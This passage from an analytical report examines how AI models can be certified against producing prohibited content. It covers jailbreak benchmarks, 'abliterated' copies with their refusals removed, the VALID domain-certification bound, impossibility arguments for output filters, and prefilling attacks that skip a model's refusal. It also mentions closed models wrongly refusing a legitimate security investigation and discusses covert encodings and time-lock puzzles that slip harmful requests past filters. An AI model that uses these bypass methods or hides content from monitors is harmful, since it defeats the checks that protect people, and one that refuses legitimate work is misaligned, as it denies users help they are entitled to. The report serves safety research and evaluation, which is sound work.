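A price in dollars is the kind of figure required to support the resistance claim, and it is more informative than a refusal rate because the testers were actively searching for weaknesses. But it applies to only one set of tools. FAR.AI states that a clean result is not a certificate of safety, and that for some models an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The prices also reflect everything a company puts around its model, including filters and monitoring. They would probably be much lower if someone ran the same weights on their own computer.

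Someone may also find a new jailbreak after certification. A developer can quickly adjust the filters on a hosted service, but cannot update the copies of an open-weight model that people already have.

Testing with single questions also misses much of what a local user can do, such as writing the first words of the model's answer or continuing the conversation. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark, under development with the Christchurch Call Foundation, that will examine how chatbots behave over a conversation. That behaviour could matter a great deal for radicalisation, because steady encouragement may be more dangerous than any one answer. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, an American counter-terrorism research centre, told WYSU (2026) that it was jarring to see some modified models cheerfully praise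 a user's idea of building a bomb.

### What a clean sheet would prove

If a model gave no usable answer to any of the 627 requests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.48%, or about one request in 210, at the 95% confidence level. This uses the same calculation as for Heron's 10,000 refusals. The table shows how the limit depends on the number of requests.

| Requests with no failures | Where the number comes from | Upper limit on the failure rate |
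|---|---|---|
| 30 | A single subject, for example | 9.5% |
| 92 | Average per model in the July pilot | 3.2% |
| 209 | One stated purpose in October | 1.4% |
| 627 | The whole October run | 0.48% |

The figure for 627 assumes that the requests are independent, but they aren't quite, because a model that refuses to explain something to a stated terrorist is more likely to refuse the stated researcher too. If the three versions always got the same response, the test would contain only 209 independent requests and the limit would be 1.4%. The large gap between the results for the terrorist and the researcher shows that the versions often got different responses, so the true limit is between the figure for 627 and 1.4%. For readers worried mainly about people who falsely claim to be researchers, 1.4% is the relevant limit anyway, because only 209 of the requests tested for that.

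The limit is also an average over subjects, so a model could be very reliable on most of them and quite unreliable on one. If 30 of the requests concerned a particular kind of weapon and the model refused them all, it might still answer nearly one in ten other requests about that kind of weapon.

Someone running the model at home can ask as often as they like. Even at a failure rate of 0.48%, 627 attempts would give them a 95% chance of at least one usable answer. At ten seconds per attempt, an unattended computer would finish in less than two hours. The attacker could even repeat a single request, since a model that refuses once may comply the next time. To show that the failure rate was below one in a million, a tester would need about three million requests without a failure, and a person or program would have to grade every answer.

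Chance also affects which models pass. If a rule failed a model for a single usable answer in 627, a model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would still pass with probability 0.999^627, or about 53%. Two equally safe models could easily get different verdicts, and so could the same model tested twice. With 134 models in the ranking, some results near the pass mark are probably due to luck. A certifier could reduce this problem by asking each question many times and publishing the failure rate and its margin of error alongside the verdict.

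The 0.48% also holds only for requests like those in the sample. A model can get a perfect score and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak that works every time, if the testers never tried it.

### Copies with their refusals removed

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its tendency to refuse while leaving most of its other abilities in place. People call the result an "abliterated" model. Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 abliterated models in October, and all of them failed. If these 13 were a fair sample of the abliterated models in circulation, at least 79% of those models would fail, at the 95% confidence level.

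The original version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 and a stripped copy scored about 3, according to CBS News. When a self-described terrorist asked for help planning a vehicle attack, the original refused, while the stripped copy gave 18 points of advice. In the pilot, two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Removing refusals does not teach a model anything about terrorism, so the original Llama must already have been able to write those answers. Its score of 97 therefore measured almost entirely its refusal training.

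Nobody checked whether the copy's advice was any good, so the drop does not show how dangerous the copy is. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and its 18 points of advice could all be banal. The result is stronger evidence of the safeguard's weakness than of the harm that followed. More capable models are the bigger worry, and CBS News reports that some models stripped of their safeguards are only months behind the best available.

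Stripped copies also appear quickly, on average less than three days after a model's release, down from more than 24 days in 2024, according to Enter.co. A certificate that took a week to issue would therefore come out after the stripped copy. Copies advertised as a stripped version of one Alibaba model appeared within a day. The testers ran one of them on a laptop, and it answered requests about explosives and a biological toxin.

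There is much less evidence that terrorists use these models. The organisation identified one extremist chatbot, which a self-described Nazi had built from a stripped model and sold for $14.88, a price that alludes to neo-Nazi number codes. It found no other evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using these models.

Its separate record of incidents lists more than 30 cases in which someone used an AI tool to help with terrorism or other mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. But those cases involve AI tools in general. The National describes one, the car bomb near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025, in which a member of the group had reportedly used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. ChatGPT is a hosted service, and the case does not show how much difference it made. The record is good evidence that some violent people use chatbots, but weak evidence that they have moved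 to local ones. A lack of known cases involving local models is not very reassuring either, because a model on a private computer leaves no logs with any company.

### Proposed duties and the dispute over hosting

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to treat terrorist misuse as a separate category, test how their models respond when a user changes the stated purpose, and extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats. After the October run, it added that developers should filter hazardous knowledge and known terrorist content out of the training data, measure how hard it is to strip each model of its safeguards before release, and publish the result. If a new model fails a shared test, the developer should not release it, and governments should be told of the failure. LBC adds that open-weight models should go first to accredited users, who could test them independently.

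The proposal to measure stripping comes closest to what a certificate needs, since it addresses the resistance claim. It would also cost little compared with training a model. The proposal to refuse release is harder to justify with the present pass mark, which only two of the 134 ranked models met. A government that made this pass mark a legal condition would ban nearly all of these models, many of them because of a few answers of unknown quality. The government would need a lower threshold or a better measure of harm.

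Tech Against Terrorism's main proposal for hosting sites is that they keep stripped copies, and other modified copies that fail an independent test, out of search results, recommendations and app stores. The sites would also require verified identity from anyone who wants these copies. The National quotes the organisation as wanting to work with open-source developers on this. CBS News describes a stronger version that would ban stripped models from public repositories. Tech Against Terrorism says it is not asking for an end to open-weight releases.

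Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 in July 2026, based on uploaders' tags. The two counts probably differ mostly in what they include, so they are not evidence of a fourfold rise. Stokel-Walker also reports that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained.

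Yacine Jernite, who heads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that the company moderates continuously and acts on models that break its content policy. He welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many, but said that some of the recommendations were incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He also said that a model stripped of its refusals is not necessarily harmful, and cited Hugging Face's investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. The company used Chinese open-weight models for that work because advanced closed models mistook the investigation for an attack and refused to help. Hunter told WYSU that police may also use models without refusals to simulate terrorist attacks.

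Meta told CBS News that Llama 3.1 undergoes safety evaluations, including simulated attacks, and that its terms forbid harmful or illegal use. The evaluations concern the model as Meta released it, which scored 97. The terms also apply to modified copies, but they are unlikely to deter someone planning a bombing.

Jernite's example shows that some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, which counts against a complete ban. It is a weaker argument against identity checks, since a security company could pass one. The practical difficulty is deciding which files the rule covers. A rule based on the word "abliterated" would catch only uploaders who use that word. A rule based on test results would avoid this problem, but the site would have to test every modified copy, and many of the originals fail as well. A company that fine-tuned one of the 81 failing models to answer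 insurance queries could find its copy hidden while the original stayed in the search results. A fairer rule would restrict only copies that score much worse than their originals, as the stripped Llama did.

Testing at that scale may be affordable. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, put the cost of the benchmark at $500. If he meant the total for all 134 models, testing 29,000 repositories would cost about $110,000. If he meant $500 per model, it would cost $14.5 million. That is a lot for a free hosting site, but not for Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face. The rule would make stripped models harder for casual users to find, but it would do little about copies people have already downloaded or verified users who pass the file on.

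## A mathematical bound on what a model will say: domain certification

Testing a model on a sample of prompts reveals little about how it responds to the rest. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) bounds the probability that a system gives a particular answer. The bound holds for every possible prompt, including jailbreaks not yet invented, which makes it the closest thing so far to a proof that a model will not produce unwanted text.

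Other certificates for safeguards guarantee less. For example, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds the share of attacks that an AI judge misses, but only while the attacks resemble those in the calibration data, so the bound does not cover an attacker who adapts.

Emde and colleagues intended the method for narrow assistants, such as a health service's chatbot that someone might ask for advice on tax fraud. Nobody has tried the method on CSAM or terrorist material.

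### The two guarantees

Let *L*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a model *L* gives exactly the answer *y* to the prompt *x*. As with extraction probability, this is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An atomic certificate covers one answer:

*L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ *ε*(*y*) for every prompt *x*

In words, no prompt can make the model give this answer with a probability above *ε*(*y*). A domain certificate covers a set *F* of forbidden answers:

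*L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ *ε* for every prompt *x* and every answer *y* in *F*

This means that no prompt can make any single forbidden answer more likely than *ε*. It doesn't limit the overall chance of getting a forbidden answer. Calculating an overall limit would require adding up the limits for all the answers in *F*, which Emde and colleagues consider intractable because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length and nobody can describe the set precisely.

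Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate about one forbidden answer a year, for which they suggest an *ε* of about 10⁻⁹. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so an answer just within the limit would appear about 0.3 times a year on average. But the limit applies to each answer separately. If the list had 1,000 answers, each just within the limit, the service could give forbidden answers about 315 times a year in total and still satisfy its certificate.

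### The guide model and the rejection step

The method, called VALID, adds a second, much smaller language model, the guide. The developer trains the guide from scratch on permitted text only, such as medical questions and answers. The system then handles each prompt as follows:

1. The main model writes a candidate answer.
2. The software calculates the probability of that answer under the main model, *L*(*y*|*x*), and under the guide, *G*(*y*). The guide sees the answer but never the prompt.
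3. The software accepts the answer if log₂[*L*(*y*|*x*) / *G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*, where *N* is the number of tokens in the answer and *k* is a threshold that the developer chooses.
4. If the software rejects the answer, the main model tries again. After *T* rejections the system abstains.

A large ratio means that the answer is much more likely under the main model than under the guide, which suggests that the answer is off topic. The threshold grows with *N* because small differences between the models add up over a long answer.

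The guide would be very safe on its own, but it generates poor text. On a toy task of sorting characters, a small specialist model produced valid sequences 60–67% of the time, compared with 91–93% for a general one. VALID uses the guide only to recognise permitted text, and the main model generates the output.

The idea comes from research on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compared a model with a "safe" model that had never seen a particular work, and limited how much more likely the first model could be to produce something similar to that work.

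### Why the bound holds for every prompt

Let *M* be the whole system, meaning the two models and the rejection step. Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt *x*,

*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*)

If the software rejects the answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the system never gives that answer, so its probability is zero. If the software accepts *y*, the rule in step 3 guarantees that *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). The main model has at most *T* tries, and each adds at most this amount to the probability that the system answers *y*, so the total is at most *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*).

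The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side because the guide is not given it. The bound therefore holds whatever prompt an attacker writes, and a forced opening is treated as part of the prompt. A jailbreak that makes the main model more likely to give a forbidden answer also raises the ratio, so the software rejects the answer. To get the answer accepted, the attacker has to find a prompt that makes the main model less likely to write it.

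Suppose a hospital builds a medical chatbot on the early version of Heron that could recite a banned manual, and sets *k* = 5 and *T* = 1. Take a 20-token sentence from the manual. The guide has only read medical text and gives each token an average probability of 1/1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰, so *G*(*y*) = 2⁻²⁰⁰. The bound is

2^(5 × 20) × 1 × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹

An attacker now finds a jailbreak under which Heron gives each token of the sentence a probability of 1/2. Heron on its own would write the sentence about once in a million attempts. But Heron gives each token 512 times the probability that the guide does, a ratio of 9 on the log scale, so the software rejects the sentence. The software would accept it only if Heron's average probability per token fell to 1/32, and then Heron would almost never write it.

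For an ordinary medical answer of the same length, the guide might give each token a probability of 1/16. If Heron gives each token a probability of 1/2, the difference is 3 and the software accepts the answer. The bound is 2²⁰, or about a million. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound does not restrict this answer, which is what the hospital would want.

The bound is much weaker for short answers. For three tokens of the manual, the same numbers give 2⁻¹⁵, or about one in 33,000.

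### What the experiments found

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The medical system used Llama 3 8B as the main model. Its guide had 184 million weights, about a fortieth as many as the main model, and took about two hours to train on eight processors. The off-topic samples were general-knowledge answers, such as answers about geography.

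They first set *k* so that the system rejected 10% of good answers. In all three subjects, the bound was then below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic samples. To see how much VALID had added in the medical case, they divided the main model's probability of giving each off-topic answer to an ordinary prompt by the bound. The median ratio was about 10²⁴.

A domain certificate is harder to get, because one badly protected sample weakens the guarantee for the whole set. The medical system reached *ε* = 10⁻⁵ while rejecting 15% of good answers. Allowing up to five tries roughly halved the rejections at most thresholds and loosened the bound only by a factor of five.

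The loss in accuracy is clearer on standard medical tests, where a question counted as correct only if the main model chose the right option and the system accepted the reference answer. On PubMedQA, which supplied the guide's training data, the score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% at *ε* = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. On the medical parts of MMLU, a general exam, the system scored only 37.1% at *ε* = 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues found that the guide treated some of the exam's wording as off topic, so a guide trained on one style of medical writing can evidently reject correct answers written in another.

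Some choices also made the task easier. The team removed off-topic answers that could pass as medical, such as "10 million people every year", and in the medical case focused on answers of at least ten tokens. For the news data, they reported the 99.99th percentile instead of the maximum because nonsensical repeated phrases had scored highest. These choices are reasonable for studying the method, but a public authority could not drop difficult cases from a list of banned texts.

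*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix the guide's narrow training. It started from Llama 3.2 1B, a small general model, and fine-tuned it to give high scores to medical answers and low scores to others. Two versions of this guide rejected off-topic text better than VALID's guide and gave tighter bounds. The method needs examples of unwanted text, but any non-medical conversation will do, so the examples can be lawful.

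A guide trained from scratch on 200,000 medical questions and answers has a training set small enough to check thoroughly, so a developer could support the data claim for the guide even if nobody could for the main model. A pretrained guide is worse for ruling out prohibited content, because the developer again doesn't know what was in its training data.

### How well the bound fits prohibited content

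The hospital's chatbot is an easy case, because terrorist manuals and sexual stories look little like ordinary medical answers. A general assistant has to write novels, summarise court cases and explain chemistry, so its guide would have to be trained on all of that and would then assign fairly high probabilities to many prohibited texts. If the guide gave a forbidden passage a probability of 1/16 per token, as it gave the medical answer above, the bound would be useless. Lowering *k* would tighten the bound, but the system would also reject more fiction and history. A company might therefore certify a medical or banking assistant this way, but the general models that most worry legislators are poor candidates.

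Even in a narrow domain, the guarantee covers strings of tokens, not their meaning. Emde and colleagues say that the guide may not be able to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can "shush" a model without aligning it. The guide also lacks the context of the question, so if a tax chatbot is asked how often to shower and answers "Once a year", the guide would accept it as an answer about tax returns. A chatbot for chemistry students would be a harder case than the hospital's, because much of a bomb-making manual could resemble its permitted text.

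A certificate also covers only the texts that somebody has listed. Changing one word of a banned manual produces a different string, which needs its own bound. Each such string will usually be improbable too, but there may be a great many of them. If every token in the 20-token sentence had two equally good options, there would be 2²⁰ versions. If each had the same 2⁻¹⁰⁰ bound as the original, their total would be 2⁻⁸⁰, which is still tiny. With 32 options per token, the total would be 1, and the certificate would not rule out the system writing some version every time. Real language lies somewhere between these cases, and nobody can count the versions for a whole category such as "encouragement of terrorism".

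Someone also has to decide what goes on the list. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want the text and whether it could cause harm. They would let a company forbid love poems because writing them uses computing power. That is sensible for a business managing its own chatbot, but two companies could honestly certify their products against different lists. For prohibited content, the list would have to come from a public authority, and the certificate would have to show which version was used.

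One practical advantage of the method is that the authority can calculate the bound for a banned text from only the text, the guide and the values of *k* and *T*. It doesn't need to run the main model or generate anything, so the developer could send it the small guide and keep the main model private. The extraction tests on books gave a probability for particular prefixes, whereas this calculation covers every prefix. The authority would still need to check that the developer used the guide and the rejection step in its service.

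### A guarantee for the system and not the model

The proof requires no assumptions about the main model. The hospital could replace Heron with the stranger's fine-tuned copy, which complies with every request, and the bound would be the same, as long as the software calculated its probabilities from the copy. VALID's bound therefore still holds on a hosted service after the fine-tuning that defeats refusal training. The company has to protect the guide, the threshold and the software that applies them.

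A person who downloads Heron, the guide and the software controls all three, and can delete the last two and run Heron alone. This takes very little skill and no fine-tuning or jailbreak. No useful bound applies to Heron alone, since Emde and colleagues know of no certificate for a general model on its own except the trivial one that a probability is at most 1.

A certificate could list cryptographic hashes for both models and the software, together with *k* and *T*. A hospital could use it to check that it had installed the certified system correctly, but the certificate would not stop a user from running the uncertified part alone. Training one model to imitate the whole system would not solve the problem either, because the proof depends on the rejection step and would not apply to the imitation.

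Domain certification also does not establish the weights claim. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could store its entire training set in its weights and still satisfy their definition, as long as its outputs were different enough. Similarly, the hospital's copy of Heron still contains the banned manual. Domain certification gives a much stronger version of the test claim for listed texts, but only when someone else operates the system.

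### Can a filter on outputs ever be complete?

VALID works without evaluating what an answer means. A filter that could recognise every harmful answer would be more useful, but several theoretical papers argue that none can exist.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish semantic censorship, which forbids meanings, from syntactic censorship, which forbids particular strings or patterns. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. A filter therefore can't catch all the malicious software a model might write. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as the team acknowledges, and it has little to do with stories or propaganda.

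The second argument applies to any text. If a manual is forbidden, an encrypted copy should be forbidden too when the user has the key. But any innocent-looking answer stands for a forbidden text in some code, and the filter can't determine which codes the user has. If the model can apply any code the user describes, the filter must either forbid every answer or permit every answer.

The argument is valid, but it depends on how freely the user can choose the code. If "Drink plenty of water" stood for an entire manual, somebody would have to write the manual into the codebook first, so the user would learn nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a practical attacker would want a code that can be used without knowing the answer in advance. An ordinary cipher meets that requirement, but it produces gibberish, which VALID would normally reject because the guide assigns it such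 a low probability.

A better code would hide the forbidden text in fluent medical sentences. VALID allows some of this, because its rule lets the main model assign probability 1 to an answer whose probability under the guide is as low as 2^(−*kN*). An answer of *N* tokens can therefore carry at most *kN* hidden bits. At *k* = 5, that is up to 1,000 bits in 200 tokens, or about 125 characters of ordinary uncompressed text. The main model would have to be able to write such sentences, and the user would have to ask many times to get a whole manual. The bound on the manual would still hold, because the system would never have written it in plain form.

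Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, similarly proved that a model can satisfy the copyright definition of Vyas and colleagues and still let a user recover training text word for word, a few bits at a time, over many prompts. Both guarantees cover each answer separately, so they don't limit what a user can assemble from several.

Glukhov and colleagues turn this into a general objection to filters. A user can ask for harmless components in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Their example is ransomware, whose individual functions also appear in ordinary programs. Even a system with only two permitted answers could leak a forbidden text if the model used one answer for 0 and the other for 1. The only complete defence they describe is to approve every possible combination of prompts and answers in advance, which turns the model into a large lookup table.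 In practice the user often needs to know how the components fit together, so someone with some expertise poses a greater threat. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) develops the objection and concludes that evaluators should measure how much a set of answers helps someone infer dangerous information, and that proper defences will make models less useful to honest users.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reached a related result through cryptography. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve. An attacker can hide a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and carries out the request, but a faster filter that uses less compute cannot detect it.

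Their theorem on output filters is stronger. For any model, they construct a second model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers, even if the filter uses more computation than the model. The theorem relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

The theorem matters less for prohibited content when the harm is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues say that filtering outputs is trivial when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful, and their example of a hard case is a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. A reader can usually recognise an abusive story or a recited manual immediately, at least in plain language. Borderline cases, such as a serious novel about abuse, are hard because people disagree about them, and more computation would not settle the disagreement. The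 theorem is also about what some model could do, and its proof uses a deliberately contrived one. It therefore rules out a filter that works for every model and every disguise, but a filter could still catch nearly all plain prohibited text from an ordinary model.

In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to a model's weights. Anyone who certifies an open-weight model already has that access. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the result as one of the limits on monitoring models in use.

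Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for such a limit in real systems. As they gave several kinds of filter more computation, the rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero for every model. However, they identified harm mainly by keywords, so some of the remaining answers counted as harmful may have been harmless text containing alarming words. The results are consistent with the theory but add little support for it.

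In June 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. This result can only matter for systems that remain useful over a wide range of requests, since a chatbot that always abstains withstands every prompt. It need not contradict Emde and colleagues' bound, which holds for every prompt, because VALID gives up most of that range and guarantees only that listed strings are improbable.

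Vassilev advises continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails whenever one is found, and limiting the damage in the meantime. A company can do this only for a model it hosts.

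## Prefilling: why a refusal at the start does not protect the rest

Someone who runs a model at home can prefill its answers because they control both sides of the conversation. Chat software joins the conversation into one text, with a marker at the start of each turn, and the model predicts each new token from everything before it. If the user types a few words after the marker that opens the model's turn, the model continues from them exactly as it would if it had produced them itself.

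Prefilling needs no training and very little skill. It matters for certificates because models usually refuse in the first few words of a response, and a user who writes those words for the model skips the refusal.

### Dividing out the opening

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the remainder once the opening is there:

*P*(whole) = *P*(opening) × *P*(remainder | opening)

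A user who types the opening doesn't have to wait for the model to produce it, so only the second factor matters:

*P*(remainder | opening) = *P*(whole) / *P*(opening)

Suppose the refusal-trained version of Heron would give a particular prohibited answer once in a billion attempts, and the opening of that answer once in a hundred million. Given the opening, the probability of the rest is then 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁸, or one in ten. A user who prefills the opening needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of getting the answer, which takes less than five minutes at ten seconds per attempt. Without prefilling, the user would need about three billion attempts, which would take about 950 years.

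Before its refusal training, Heron might have produced the opening one time in ten and, after that opening, the remainder one time in ten, so the whole answer had a probability of 1%. The training made the whole answer ten million times less likely, entirely by suppressing the opening. Someone who prefills the opening therefore still gets the remainder one time in ten.

More generally, if a certificate guarantees that *P*(whole) is at most *ε*, the remainder can still have probability up to *ε* / *P*(opening) given the opening. If *P*(opening) is as low as *ε*, this limit is 1 and excludes nothing. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The model would never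 start that answer itself, but would always complete it if a user supplied the first token.

The same division applies to a test result. A model might refuse every request in a benchmark, but if it almost never begins an answer agreeably, the result puts no limit on what follows an agreeable beginning. (Domain certification avoids the problem, but only on a system that someone else operates.)

### How shallow refusal training is

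Real models come fairly close to the extreme case. Qi and colleagues compared two small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with the versions that Meta and Google had trained to refuse. Each refusal-trained model had one or two stock phrases of apology or inability, and it began more than 96% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with one of them.

The team then forced the models without refusal training to begin with such a phrase. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The models had evidently learned from ordinary text that an apology leads to a refusal. Refusal training can therefore take a shortcut by making the apology likely and changing little else.

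To see whether the developers' training had taken this shortcut, the team fed harmful answers through both versions of each model and compared their predictions at every position. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = the sum of *p*(*v*) × log[*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)] over all tokens *v*

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the refusal-trained and untrained versions give to *v* as the next token. *D* is zero when the versions agree completely. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so a few words into a harmful answer the refusal-trained model was making nearly the same predictions as the untrained one.

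Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training examples. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores answers that the model itself produces. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, training almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it has little chance to penalise one.

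Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training changes the weights most where the model predicts badly. Once the first words of a refusal are given, the model already predicts the rest well before this training, so there is little to correct. They prove that if the model already gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − *ε*, the sensitivity of its predictions to the weights is below *C*√(2*ε*), where *C* is a constant. Training on that token therefore has less effect as *ε* shrinks.

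The proof describes an idealised model. In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off nearer 0.5 than 1. At 0.5 the formula gives a limit of *C*, which is no restriction, so the theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the refusal-trained Llama 2 continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers and got harmful answers from all of them, often with success rates above 95%.

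All of these experiments used language models, so there is no need to extrapolate from image models. But they tested mixed sets of harmful requests or requests about weapons, and none measured sexual writing about children separately.

### Training a model to recover

To supply the missing examples of a model breaking off a harmful answer, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time, they put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities.

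| Length of forced opening | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

This is a large improvement, and answer quality fell only slightly. In a standard comparison, the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model also became harder to jailbreak by other means, including repeated sampling with unusual settings.

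But every opening in the table is shorter than the longest ones used in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer ones. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to recover refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The ordinary version almost never refused. Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model that resisted short openings well, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a model to recover only moves the point of failure further into the answer.

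Their count probably somewhat overstates the models' failures. For these models, the team searched the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases, so an answer counted as a failure even if it drifted into harmless generalities or refused a paragraph later.

Other teams have tried to spread the effect of training through the whole answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of the training examples. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and the models resisted prefilling better. Lyu and colleagues doubt that extending the effect deeper into the answer is enough, because a model can start producing harmful text at any point, even after a long refusal. They propose training the model to recover from whichever position is currently weakest.

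*ShallowDefend* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses the shallowness. The model learns to write an explicit decision first and then a reply that follows from it. Tests confirmed that the decision controls the reply. This is useful to a company that runs the model itself, but someone who runs the model locally can write the decision in the model's place.

Another possibility is to intervene during pretraining. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, inserted short safety verdicts throughout the pretraining text, roughly every hundred words, and ended a document after any passage their classifier judged unsafe. A model trained on this text learns to assess its own output as it writes and to stop when the verdict is bad. In models with 1.7 billion weights, this substantially reduced the success of both prefilling and fine-tuning attacks. They assumed that the attacker could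 reach the model only through a company's service. A local user could replace every bad verdict with a good one as it appeared, which is a harder test than those they ran.

The most effective remedy in these studies is a separate check that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activations show when it is writing something harmful, even as it continues. The signal is clearest if the software inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. A simple classifier that reads the activations at that marker stopped nearly all harmful answers, even after openings of 2,500 tokens, and seldom interrupted harmless ones. A hosted service could add this check with little overhead, but someone running the model locally can leave it out.

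The retraining does not settle the resistance claim either. Qi and colleagues found that their improved model withstood fine-tuning on harmless data better than the original did, but was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. They also devised a form of fine-tuning that keeps the first few tokens close to the original model's predictions. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6% with this method and 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose the method on its customers, but someone with a copy of the weights can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

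### What prefilling can bring out

Prefilling does not change a model's weights, so it can expose learned content that the model would otherwise refuse to output, but not content the model never learned.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides a harmless demonstration. Several Chinese developers train their models to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The team asked two of Alibaba's Qwen models 90 questions on such subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. When the team wrote the start of the answer for them, the models gave noticeably more correct facts. The team supplied no information about the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the weights.

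In one of the two models, forced openings also produced more false statements. A forced opening commits the model to answering even when it can't answer accurately. A model with little accurate information about explosives may continue the opening with confidently worded instructions that would not work.

Prefilling is therefore a greater concern for abusive stories than for terrorist manuals. A model that can write fiction needs little else to write the stories, but its weights may not contain the technical details needed for the manuals.

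It is hard to establish what a model has never learned, because a model can work out things that nobody taught it. Li and colleagues tested this in an artificial world of invented drugs and effects. They classed statements about what a drug does, including its side effects, as harmless, and statements telling someone which drug would cause a given injury as harmful. They then removed every harmful statement from the training data. When they forced the opening of the model's answer, it still named a drug that would cause the injury in 30.6% of cases, apparently by reversing the statements about side effects.

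Removing the side effects as well brought the figure close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The models were tiny and the world was far simpler than chemistry, so the percentages mean little outside the experiment. The experiment does show that a model can still be able to give the harmful answer after a developer deletes every harmful sentence.

The user may also supply the missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained without certain biology texts could still use such information when it was in the prompt, and a long forced opening can also provide it. But someone who can write 500 tokens of a working manual already has part of what they are asking for, so a failure after a long opening is less alarming than one after five words.

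### Forced openings in a certificate

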